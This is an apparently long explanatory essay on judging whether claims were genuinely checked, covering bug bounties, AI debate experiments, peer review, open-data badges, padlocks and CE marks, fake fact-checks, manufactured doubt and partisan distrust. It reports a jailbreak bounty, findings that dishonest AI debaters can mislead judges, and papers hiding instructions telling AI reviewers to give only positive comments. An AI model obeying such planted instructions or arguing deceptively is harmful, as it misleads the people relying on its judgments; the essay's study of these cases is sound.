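Software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. Google paid nearly $12 million to more than 600 researchers in 2024. But buyers who want a flaw kept secret may pay more for it. In 2024 a broker called Crowdfense was advertising $5 million to $7 million for ways of breaking into iPhones, while Apple's top standard award was $2 million even after an increase in 2025. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weaker evidence of security when the people best able to claim it could earn more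 by selling the flaw elsewhere.

How much an unclaimed prize shows also depends on when the offer was open. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates offered $10,000 prizes for breaking test versions of McEliece encryption, which it numbered by how long a crude search would take. When the contest ended in May 2024, the hardest version anyone had broken was number 83. In 2026 Saarinen used AI systems to develop an attack that broke five harder ones, including number 252, which took a laptop just over six minutes. These versions had unusual settings that made them vulnerable to the attack, so the result does not threaten Classic McEliece. But two years earlier, someone could have pointed to the five unclaimed prizes, worth $50,000 in total, as evidence that those settings were safe.

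Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would make a protected version of its AI system answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 people who tried found one in about 3,000 hours. The company then opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025. Four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. The larger number of participants may not fully explain the different result, because the later version also refused fewer harmless requests, which may have made it easier to break.

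Bounties work less well for claims that are probably true, because the more trustworthy a claim seems, the larger the prize has to be to make checking it worthwhile. In the example of the water report, a proper check costs an engineer $15,000. If there is a 20% chance that the report is wrong, and a 60% chance that the engineer would find the error if it is, the prize would have to exceed $125,000 before the check was worth doing for the money.

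ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to check published research papers, including the data and code, whether or not they find errors. Dementia Researcher reports that reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus bonuses of up to 2,500 francs that rise with the seriousness of any errors. The programme's founder, Malte Elson, and his colleagues argue that researchers discover most errors by coincidence and rarely get any reward for it (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, in *ERЯOR*).

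A check that finds no errors is also informative, because readers know that somebody had a reason to look and did. ERROR also pays authors whose work proves reliable. But authors must agree to the check and supply their data, and those who suspect a mistake may well refuse. The papers it examines therefore can't show how common errors are in other papers. The programme is also small. Its grant of 250,000 francs over four years would cover at most 250 papers at the full base fee, even without bonuses or payments to authors.

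### Two AI systems arguing before a layperson

In all these contests, experts decide whether a challenge has succeeded. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a judge who knows less could decide after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. The judge would only need to recognise a flaw once the other side had pointed it out.

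Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about long stories. Two AI debaters who could read the story each defended one of two possible answers before a judge who could not read it. A program confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, and weaker AI models acting as judges did so 76% of the time. When judges heard a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time, accuracy was about 78% for humans and 54% for AI models. Without help, accuracy was 60% for humans and 48% for AI models.

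These good results come from judges who could have understood the text but hadn't been given it. A larger study that year, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used weaker AI models as judges and included questions in mathematics, science and logic. Debate again beat a single adviser. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read something the judge could not, and results on the other questions were mixed. The resident has the whole water report but can't understand it, so her situation is closer to the questions on which debate helped less.

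People also bring opinions to a debate. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had AI systems debate disputed COVID-19 claims before judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Judges who heard both sides were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who heard one adviser. The gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics.

Hearing both sides can mislead a judge who would have done better alone. Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna found in 2025 that fairly small AI models acting as judges often preferred a persuasive false answer to a true one, with high confidence. In earlier experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano also found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed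 a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, provided that the honest argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in how likely each step is.

Nor can a debate expose an error that both AI systems share, since neither will challenge it.

### What to ask about a claim that has survived

When the council tells the resident that its report has withstood eight months of public scrutiny, she can ask who tried to refute it. A list of engineers who examined the data and found no errors would be much stronger evidence than a count of downloads. She can also ask what the engineers stood to gain, since an engineer who hopes for work from the council has little reason to find fault.

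She should find out how long they spent, because a report posted on a website for eight months may have received only one afternoon of work. She can also ask what tools they used and when. If they relied on an AI system that newer models have since overtaken, the council could have the report examined again, as cryptographers now re-examine schemes that had seemed safe for years.

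## Signs that a check took place, and how they are faked

The council could respond to such questions by printing "Independently verified" on the report's cover, whether or not an engineer has opened the report. The resident can't watch engineers at work, so she has to judge from signs like this one whether a check took place.

A sign that a report has been checked is informative if it is more likely to appear on a checked report than on an unchecked one. Suppose engineers have checked half of all reports, and every checked report carries a label saying so. If one in ten unchecked reports also carries the label, 91% of labelled reports have been checked. If nine in ten do, only 53% have, and seeing the label should hardly change a layperson's belief about whether a report was checked.

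Whether a sign of checking can be trusted often depends on how hard it is to fake. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can show employers which applicants are able, even if they learned nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one. Likewise, a sign of checking has to be harder to produce without a real check than with one. Expense alone isn't enough, because a careless council pays as much for a gold seal as a careful one.

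### From a bare badge to money at stake

A badge alone is weak evidence that a check took place. The website Made by Human offers free badges for people's work, including one that reads "Human in the Loop". Anyone can download it, so it shows only that somebody wanted to display it.

A label that names the checker is better than one that doesn't, because the resident can ask that person. Anyone who fakes the label must either invent an engineer, who won't be on the official register, or use the name of a real one, who may deny having checked the report when she calls. But she can't tell from the name how carefully the engineer looked.

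She can learn more from a published account of the check. Even without knowing any engineering, she could notice from it that the engineer never visited the plant, or that the engineer examined a January draft when the council published a different version in March.

A layperson can also look at what faults the checker has found in the past. Suppose 20% of reports are faulty and a careful engineer catches 90% of those. That engineer rejects 18% of reports, so the chance of passing 20 in a row is only 1.9%. Somebody who stamps everything will always pass 20 in a row. Such a run therefore suggests that nobody is really checking, even though a council might advertise it as a perfect record.

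Organisations may hesitate to publish errors for fear of losing trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that the public had more trust in researchers who criticised their own work and planned reforms. It also cites an earlier experiment in which hearing about reforms made people trust psychology less, so the fear has some basis.

Money at stake comes closest to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose an engineer charges $40,000 for a review and deposits $500,000 that goes to the town if the report turns out to be wrong. A proper check costs $15,000 and leaves a 2.4% chance of error after a pass, so an engineer who checks before signing expects to lose about $12,000 of the deposit and still expects to profit. An engineer who signs without checking faces a 20% chance of error and expects to lose $100,000, which is more than the fee. Someone else must hold the deposit, because a dishonest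 engineer could otherwise spend it.

### Published reviews

Most journals tell readers only that a paper has passed peer review. Some also publish the reviewers' reports, and *Nature* has done so for all research papers submitted since June 2025. *Implicit reporting standards in bibliometric research* (2025) examined 182 published reviews of studies that analyse patterns in academic publishing. Reviews of journal articles and conference papers ranged from 31 to 2,605 words. Even a layperson who can't judge a review's content can see that 31 words are poor evidence of a thorough review.

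Reviewers are less willing to sign their reports. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) mentions an experiment in which five journals told reviewers that their reports would appear anonymously unless they signed them. According to *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024), only 8% agreed to sign. Readers therefore often can't tell who wrote the reports they can read.

There is a large grey area between a real review and a fake one. *What is wrong with MDPI* discusses a big open-access publisher whose journals do send papers to reviewers. It quotes an academic who puts little effort into these reviews because a paper they want to reject will come back for revision anyway. It also suggests that other publishers have the same problems with review quality. Unless the journal publishes the reviewer's report, readers see only the words "peer reviewed", whether the reviewer spent a day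 on the paper or ten minutes.

### Open-data badges

In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began putting badges on papers whose authors had published their data. The badge was a reliable sign that the data existed. For *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (2016), Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues looked for the data behind 46 papers with badges and found them every time. In four similar journals without badges, the data were available for only 15 of the 37 papers whose authors reported posting them online.

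A promise to share data, without a badge or a deadline, is an even weaker sign because it takes no effort to make. *Assessing computational reproducibility in Behavior Research Methods* cites a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share their data. When researchers asked for the data, they received it for only 122 papers, or 6.8%.

The badge was much weaker evidence that the results were right. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) chose 25 papers with badges and usable data and tried to reproduce some of the main numbers. They succeeded for nine papers without the authors' help and six more with it. The remaining discrepancies did not seem to affect the papers' conclusions. In *What's in a badge?*, Crüwell, Apthorp and Baker (2023) had a team try to reproduce all 14 papers in a later issue.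 The team reproduced one exactly and three more with minor deviations.

The journal had awarded these badges largely on the basis of authors' declarations. Its editor, Patricia Bauer, replied that the form had not explicitly asked authors for their analysis code, and that many had probably shared data for other reasons, such as helping colleagues reuse them. This is a fair defence of the authors, but it confirms that readers shouldn't take the badge to mean that anybody had rerun the analysis. The journal did not require anyone to try, and a typical attempt took Hardwicke's team seven hours. The badge shows that a paper is checkable, and *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*, which favours such badges, expects publishers to apply them rigorously.

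A sign that a check took place helps only people who recognise it. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in which laypeople and people with doctorates read summaries of invented studies. Both groups trusted studies with about 1,000 participants more than studies with about ten. People with doctorates also trusted a replication more than a first study, but laypeople did not. Neither group trusted a study more because the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Each experiment had only about 90 participants, so it could have missed small effects.

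### The padlock and the CE mark

For years, web browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. The padlock meant only that outsiders could not read or alter what passed between the browser and the site, not that the site's owner was honest.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser. Only 11% gave the padlock its correct meaning and no other. Among people who mentioned the padlock when judging an online shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The survey asked directly about trust, so people may have paid more attention to the padlock than they do when shopping.

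Criminals exploited this confusion. Site owners once had to pay for the certificates behind the padlock, but by 2016 they could get them free and automatically. TechRadar's *Phishing sites trick users with fake HTTPS padlock* reports that 49% of phishing sites, which imitate other sites to steal passwords, displayed the padlock in late 2018. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the FBI warned people in 2019 against trusting a site because of its padlock. Bitdefender notes that most phishing sites had the padlock by 2023, when Google replaced it in Chrome with a more neutral icon.

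Those padlocks were genuine, because the connections were encrypted. A genuine sign can still mislead people if they believe it means more than it does. A "Calculations verified" label could mislead the resident in the same way if an engineer had rerun the sums but never questioned the corrosion rate.

People also misread the CE mark on toys, phone chargers and medical devices in Europe. It is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU requirements, and many products can carry it without independent testing. Riskier products need approval from an independent body, whose four-digit number appears beside the mark.

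Even the number can mean less than a buyer assumes. Until 2010 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a CE mark and such a number, although it had filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, and women who thought this meant an outsider had tested their implants had misunderstood the check. The EU's highest court later ruled that such firms had no general duty to test the implants.

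The EU's AI Act extends the CE mark to high-risk AI systems, including some that help run water supplies. For most high-risk systems, the developer will carry out the assessment itself.

### A label from a tutor the students knew

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, October 2026) describes a label that had a real check behind it. At King's College London, a lecturer used an AI system to make podcasts, lists of questions and answers, and study guides for half of a first-year economics course. A teaching assistant compared everything with the course materials and corrected what was vague or wrong. Students received the corrected versions with the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the teaching assistant's name.

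Interviews and feedback from 36 students suggest that they trusted the graduate teaching assistant (GTA) more than the label. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." Another took the material seriously when they saw the name of someone they had spoken to in tutorials. Dang and Nguyen think an unknown or anonymous checker may not inspire the same trust, though they didn't test this.

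They conclude that the label encouraged students to use the material but didn't stop them from scrutinizing it. The interviews support this only in part. One student became more critical, but another stopped waiting for mistakes and relaxed, and a third was glad to concentrate on understanding instead of checking facts. Relaxing was reasonable here because the assistant had checked the material. If the assistant had stopped checking, those students might not have noticed.

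The share of exam marks below 60% was 24.7 percentage points lower than the other half of the course would predict, but much of this difference came from worse marks in the other half. No students received the same material without a check, so the study can't show how much the checking contributed.

Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can keep its effect after the checking behind it has become cursory. The assistant and lecturer spent about 30 minutes on each week's material, mostly on checking. If the AI system produced ten times as much and they had no more time, each item would get a tenth of the attention, but the label would look the same. An update to the AI system could also introduce new kinds of mistakes. Dang and Nguyen advise universities to record who checked each item, how long it took and what they changed, so that a decline shows up before it harms students. A resident who doesn't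 understand corrosion could use a similar log to spot a problem, such as an engineer spending an afternoon on reports that used to take three weeks.

### Counterfeit checks

The labels described so far exaggerated or outlasted a real check, but others have no real check behind them. Predatory journals charge authors to publish and claim to review papers, but do so badly or not at all. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of an obviously flawed paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published his results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 submissions drew comments about the paper's scientific problems.

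Houghton (2022) argues in *Keep calm and carry on* that the alarm about predatory journals is exaggerated. Other researchers seldom cite these journals, and journals from respected publishers, including Sage and Elsevier, also accepted Bohannon's paper. Elsevier's Australian branch had taken money from a drug company for six publications that looked like medical journals. In one issue, nine of the 29 articles were about the company's painkiller Vioxx, and all nine reached positive conclusions.

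Houghton is right that a famous publisher's name doesn't guarantee a check. But low citation counts mainly show that researchers ignore predatory journals. A patient who finds a supposedly peer-reviewed paper about a miracle cure is less likely than a researcher to recognise that the journal is fake.

Paper mills sell invented or worthless papers to researchers who need publications, and try to get the papers into genuine journals. Some also supply fake reviewers. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers after discovering a ring of fake accounts, which at least one author had used to review his own work. In 2023 Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 papers, many from special issues that fraudsters had infiltrated. The journals were real and their review systems were running, so a reader who looked up the journal would have found nothing wrong.

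Fact-checking is easy to imitate because its form is familiar. During a televised election debate in 2019, the press office of Britain's Conservative Party renamed its Twitter account "factcheckUK" and used it to promote the party's case. In March 2022 ProPublica reported on pro-Russian videos that claimed to debunk Ukrainian fakes. Researchers at Clemson University found no sign that anyone had circulated the fakes before the videos debunked them. The people behind the videos seem to have made the fakes themselves, which ensured that they could refute them.

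The International Fact-Checking Network publishes a list of organisations that have passed an outside assessment, which helps people who know about it. But this sign can be imitated too. In 2025 Russian organisations, including the state news agency TASS, founded a "Global Fact-Checking Network".

Signs of expertise can be faked in similar ways. *Misplaced trust in expertise* gives the example of Del Bigtree, a television producer without medical training who leads an anti-vaccination group he founded. A title in one's own organisation is a credential that nobody else has checked. According to the paper, real experts who make unsupported claims are more dangerous, because their credentials are genuine. It concludes that laypeople who trust them are not always gullible, though warning signs are often available. Even a genuine credential shows at most that its holder could have made a competent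 check.

### What false labels cost the resident

Suppose 1,000 water reports carry the label "passed". If engineers checked all of them and catch 90% of faults, 2.4% of the reports are wrong. Now suppose 300 of the reports were never checked. About 17 of the 700 checked reports are wrong, as are 60 of the other 300, if they are no worse than the average unchecked report. The resident can't tell which reports were checked, so her chance of having a wrong one is 7.7%.

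Reports with false labels are probably worse than average, because a firm that suspects its work is poor has more reason to avoid a real check. If they are twice as likely to contain errors, 120 of the 300 do.

| What lies behind the labels | Chance that a labelled report is wrong |
|---|---|
| A real check in every case | 2.4% |
| No check behind 30% of them | 7.7% |
| No check behind 30%, and those reports are twice as likely to be faulty | 13.7% |

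In the second case, most of the errors are in the reports that nobody checked. If genuine checkers caught every fault, the chance of error would fall only to 6.0%. Finding and removing half of the false labels would lower it to 5.5%. A town that already has good engineers may therefore gain more from a public register of their reviews than from improving the reviews.

### Manufactured doubt

The opposite fraud makes a well-checked claim look unsettled. In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how the tobacco industry did this. By the end of 1953, newspapers were reporting strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The heads of six tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and set up a research committee under a prominent geneticist. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that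 drew attention to research favouring the industry. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

Much of the research they promoted was genuine. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a simulation to show why it could still mislead people. In medical terms, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this at first. Each scientist who thinks the new treatment may be better tries it on some patients and shares the results. Policymakers start out sceptical and learn from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result but passes on only those in which the new treatment did badly.

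If the new treatment works 55% of the time, about 26% of honest trials with ten patients will have more failures than successes. With 20 scientists running such trials, the propagandist has about five genuine but discouraging results to pass on in each round. In many of the simulations, every scientist became more than 99% confident of the truth while policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

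Policymakers did better when they listened to more of the scientists directly, and when trials were larger. About 13% of trials with 100 patients would favour the old treatment by chance, compared with fewer than one in a thousand trials with 1,000 patients. Adding scientists did not necessarily help, because policymakers who still listened to the same few did not hear directly about the extra results favouring the new treatment, while the propagandist had more results favouring the old one to choose from.

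Companies can also run their own trials and publish only the convenient ones. Weatherall and colleagues found that this works better with many tiny trials than with a few large ones. Honest journalists can cause some of the same harm. In simulations where a journalist reported one result from each side in every round, policymakers took longer to accept the truth.

The policymakers in the model treat the results the propagandist selects as ordinary evidence. They can count a result twice if they hear it from a scientist and then from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern. Real people can do better if they know who chose the results and why.

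A petition can select people who agree with a claim, just as selective reporting picks results that support it. A petition that began circulating in 1998 denied that greenhouse gases were causing dangerous warming, and its organisers now claim more than 31,000 American signatories with scientific training. It came with a letter from Frederick Seitz and an article laid out like one from the National Academy of Sciences' journal, which led the Academy to dissociate itself from the petition. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, and more than ten million Americans had one. The organisers list 39 of the signatories as climatologists. The number of signatures means little unless readers also know how many people could have signed and how many of those people study the subject.

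The resident could face the same tactic from a construction firm that hopes to build the new plant. If the old plant is sound, but 5% of 2,000 corrosion readings look alarming because of measurement error, the firm can publicise 100 genuine readings. She should ask how many readings there were in total.

### What generative AI has changed

Many signs of a check used to work because they took effort to fake. Writing a convincing ten-page engineering review once required somebody who knew engineering. By 2026 anyone could produce one with an AI system in minutes, along with a website for the firm that supposedly wrote it. The length and fluency of a published review are now much weaker evidence that a specialist read the report under review.

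In 2025 the AI-detection company Pangram estimated that 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, were entirely AI-generated. Such a review may still find real errors, as AI reviewers often do, but it is not a sign that a researcher has studied the paper. Some authors have also tried to manipulate AI reviewers. That same year, the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 papers containing hidden instructions for them, such as to give only positive comments.

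Claims that a person checked the work are also harder to believe, because checking takes up time that AI would save. The Reuters Institute's *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media* points out that having a person approve every step undercuts AI's main attraction, which is doing more work with less human involvement. It adds that audiences doubt journalists are doing this checking well.

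The EU's AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A missing label can therefore mean that a person wrote the article, that a person reviewed AI-generated text, or that the publisher ignored the rule or didn't know AI had been used. In a survey of more than 200 people in publishing, 63.5% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use, according to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool*. The figure comes from the launch notice for a tool that does such checks, so its publisher had an interest in reporting it.

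The Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* describes other efforts to show where a text came from, using detectors or data attached to the file. The resident wants to know whether anyone competent checked the water report, but even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show only who or what wrote it.

AI has weakened signs less when they depend on someone the faker doesn't control. It can't add a false engineer to a well-kept official register or put money into an account, and it can't easily forge the engineer's digital signature on the report. But a signature can be genuine even when the signer doesn't understand what they are signing, as happened with the people who approved the Bybit transaction.

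### Questions to ask about a claimed check

A resident who knows no engineering can still ask these questions, starting with the easiest:

1. What does the label promise? If it promises only that the data are public, the report is merely checkable, and its chance of error is still 20%. If it promises that an engineer checked the sums, she has reason to trust the sums but not the forecast.
2. Does the checker confirm it? She should get the engineer's contact details from the official register and not from the report. In the example where 30% of labels are false, a call that exposes two-thirds of the false ones would lower her chance of having a wrong report from 7.7% to 4.6%.
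3. What did the checker examine, and when? A dated account that covers the published version and its main assumptions is good evidence, especially if the plant's staff confirm that the engineer visited. A long account alone is worth little now that AI can write one.
4. What has the checker rejected? A rejection that another council confirms is good evidence that the engineer doesn't simply stamp everything. Twenty passes without one should worry her if faulty reports are common.
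5. What does the checker lose by being wrong? A large deposit that someone else holds is strong evidence of a real check. If the engineer has nothing at stake, she learns little, because honest volunteers may have nothing at stake either.

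## What checking can do for people who distrust the checkers

These questions can help a resident who would believe the report if a good engineer had approved it. Her neighbour is harder to help, because he thinks the town's engineers protect the council and expects them to approve the report whatever state the plant is in.

A thorough check might give the neighbour good reason to believe the report without persuading him, just as sound election audits have failed to persuade many voters. The same check can also be stronger evidence for one person than for another. If the neighbour once saw the engineer sign a form without reading it, the engineer's approval is weaker evidence for him than for the resident, who doesn't know about it.

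### What a biased checker's verdict is worth

A pass from engineers who would pass anything is worthless, but most bias is less complete than that. Suppose a fact-checker leans to the left. She calls 90% of the right's false claims false, but also 45% of its true ones. With claims from the left, she catches only 40% of the false ones and wrongly condemns 2% of the true ones. If half of each side's claims are false, her verdicts are worth this much:

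| Her verdict | On a claim from the right | On a claim from the left |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | 67% likely to be false | 95% likely to be false |
| "True" | 85% likely to be true | 62% likely to be true |

Suppose a right-wing voter knows exactly how biased a left-wing fact-checker is. When she condemns a claim from the right, he should still become somewhat more doubtful of it. He should take her much more seriously when she condemns a claim from the left, because her bias makes her unlikely to do so without strong evidence. The same applies when a checker's finding goes against her own interests. A shrewd checker can exploit this by criticising her own side over trifles, so it matters whether the finding hurts her or her side.

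The voter may also overestimate the checker's bias. If he thinks she condemns 90% of the right's true claims, he will learn nothing from her condemnations, however accurate they are.

### Reasons for distrust

Experts sometimes give people grounds for doubt. The Norwegian journalist Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, recalls that experts made mistakes during the COVID-19 pandemic and that much of their advice rested on value judgments. Epidemiologists know how to slow a virus but have no special knowledge of how much freedom people should give up to do so. Some groups have older reasons for doubt, because scientists have carried out unethical experiments on non-white people, and this has made some populations less willing to take part in research.

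Experts can also lose trust by taking sides in politics. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 3,885 Americans who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump. A random half read about the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63. It lowered their trust in US scientists generally by only about 0.15.

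Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had. The endorsement lost the journal readers for its health information and barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

The Trump supporters had learned something about the journal's editors. Trust fell two to three times as much among those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure the journal had made one, which suggests that they were reacting to new information and not just to an irritating reminder. But an editorial about a candidate is weak evidence about the accuracy of an article on vaccines. Some loss of trust was reasonable, though perhaps not enough to justify avoiding the article.

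### Distrust that follows the party

Recent polling suggests that party loyalty greatly affects trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. *One Year In* (2026), a national poll by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that the share of Democrats who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% in spring 2025 to 34% a year later. Among Republicans, it rose from 63% to 67%.

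Republicans had turned against the agency earlier. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports that the share of Republicans who told Gallup it was doing a good or excellent job fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. By September 2026 the share was 32%, compared with 20% among Democrats. Only about 600 people answered the question in 2026, so that year's party figures are rough.

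Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. did overhaul the agency's leadership and narrow its routine vaccine recommendations. In the Harvard poll, 68% of people thought leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health advice. Someone who thinks the new leaders ignore evidence should trust the agency less. But the two parties responded to the same changes in opposite directions, so they can't both be right about whether the agency's advice got better. Few of the people polled could have assessed the vaccine studies themselves, and many probably judged the agency by who was running it.

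People who lose trust in an agency don't always reject what it used to recommend. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines remains high in both parties. In the Harvard poll, 70% of people still trusted their local health agency and 66% trusted their state's, compared with 50% for the CDC. So people who distrust one checker may still believe another who says the same thing.

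Trust in scientists has been steadier. Pew Research Center's *Americans' confidence in scientists*, published in January 2026, reports that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. The gap has been about the same since 2021. Republicans trust fact-checkers less, and 70% told Pew in 2019 that fact-checkers favour one side. Even so, 63% of Americans surveyed by Boston University in early 2025 wanted independent fact-checkers to verify social media posts, and 48% supported having users do it.

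Many countries do not show this partisan pattern. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. In 41 countries, trust had no clear link to being on the left or right, and in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more. Cologna and colleagues suggest that what political leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology. If so, much distrust comes from people's choice of leaders rather than from anything they know about scientists.

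### Echo chambers

C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* describes a kind of distrust that is much harder to shift. People in an echo chamber have learned in advance not to believe outsiders, even if they hear from them every day. This differs from an epistemic bubble, where people don't hear from outsiders and so can learn a great deal by meeting some. An echo chamber also differs from manufactured doubt, because it discredits the people who present the evidence rather than making the evidence look weak.

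Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the group, and that these people will deny it. When outsiders do deny it, the leader's prediction comes true, so the denial doesn't count against him and may even make his followers trust him more. It shouldn't increase their trust, because outsiders would also deny the story if there were no ghosts. But followers who think only about whether the prediction came true may not notice this.

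Nguyen argues that people in an echo chamber can reason almost as well as anyone else. Everybody has to trust some sources over others, and an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of the people around them. Members of an echo chamber go wrong because they trust the wrong people, and they can't easily discover this by asking those people.

People who distrust expert checkers may also reject a check by one of their own. In 2016 members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant in Washington was holding children as sex slaves. One member, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle to free the children and found that none were being held there. Other members decided that he was a paid actor.

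Nguyen thinks an outsider may have to earn a member's trust personally before any evidence can help. He gives the example of Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting Black to dinner. This may be the best approach for a committed member, but it is too slow for a town that must decide about its water plant this year.

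### Whether fact-checks work on people who distrust them

Most people who distrust fact-checkers don't seem to be in an echo chamber this strong, because fact-checks still change their minds. In 2024, Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

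People can accept a correction without changing sides. During the 2016 campaign, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people a correction of Trump's claims about rising crime. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked him just as much. In 2020 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. These also reduced false beliefs, by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale.

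Giving reasons helps. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. On the misleading posts, some participants saw only a warning that either experts or other users had found the post misleading. Others saw a user-written note explaining what was wrong, and a control group saw no fact-checks.

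| Fact-check | Average trust (0 to 1) | Rise in how misleading people thought the post was |
|---|---|---|
| Warning from experts | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Warning from users | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Users' note with reasons | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

When warnings gave no reasons, people trusted those from users slightly less than those from experts, so the notes did better because they gave reasons, not because ordinary people wrote them. Expert notes that gave reasons might have done better still, but the experiment didn't include any. It also used only notes that people with different views had already rated helpful on the social network X.

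Party loyalty had some effect. Trump supporters rated the notes 0.58 on average and Biden supporters 0.68, and both groups trusted fact-checks a little less when the misleading post suited their own side. But the notes made misleading posts look more misleading to both groups.

In all these experiments, researchers showed people the fact-check. Outside a laboratory, people who distrust a checker can avoid the check, as many Trump supporters in Zhang's study did with the *Nature* article.

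### Checkers from both sides

One remedy is to find a checker from the distrustful side. Adam Berinsky tested this with the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would set up "death panels" to decide who received care. People were more willing to reject the rumour when a Republican politician refuted it than when a Democrat or a nonpartisan source did. The Republican's word deserved more weight, because his party stood to gain from the rumour.

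It seems harder to raise trust in experts as a group. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that conservatives trusted scientists less than liberals did in every scientific occupation it covered. It also tested five short interventions to raise conservatives' trust, including appeals to conservative values, and none worked.

Opponents can also investigate a question together. Daniel Kahneman found in 2010 that everyday happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. They reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people. Each had a reason to look for the other's mistakes, so their agreement is better evidence than either could have provided alone. It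 is less clear whether laypeople trust joint work more.

The neighbour could try something similar by naming an engineer he would believe. Before seeing any results, that engineer and the council's could agree on which tests would settle their dispute. If the neighbour then rejects his own engineer's verdict only because it is a pass, he will have shown that no check could satisfy him.

### Requiring agreement across camps

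X requires this kind of agreement from its users. Any contributor can propose a note on a post, and others rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or unhelpful (0). In its basic form, X's algorithm models each rating as

μ + a + h + vw

where μ is the average rating of all notes, a is how generous the rater is, h is how helpful the note is apart from its politics, and v and w are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm works out these positions from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. A note appears publicly if h is at least 0.4.

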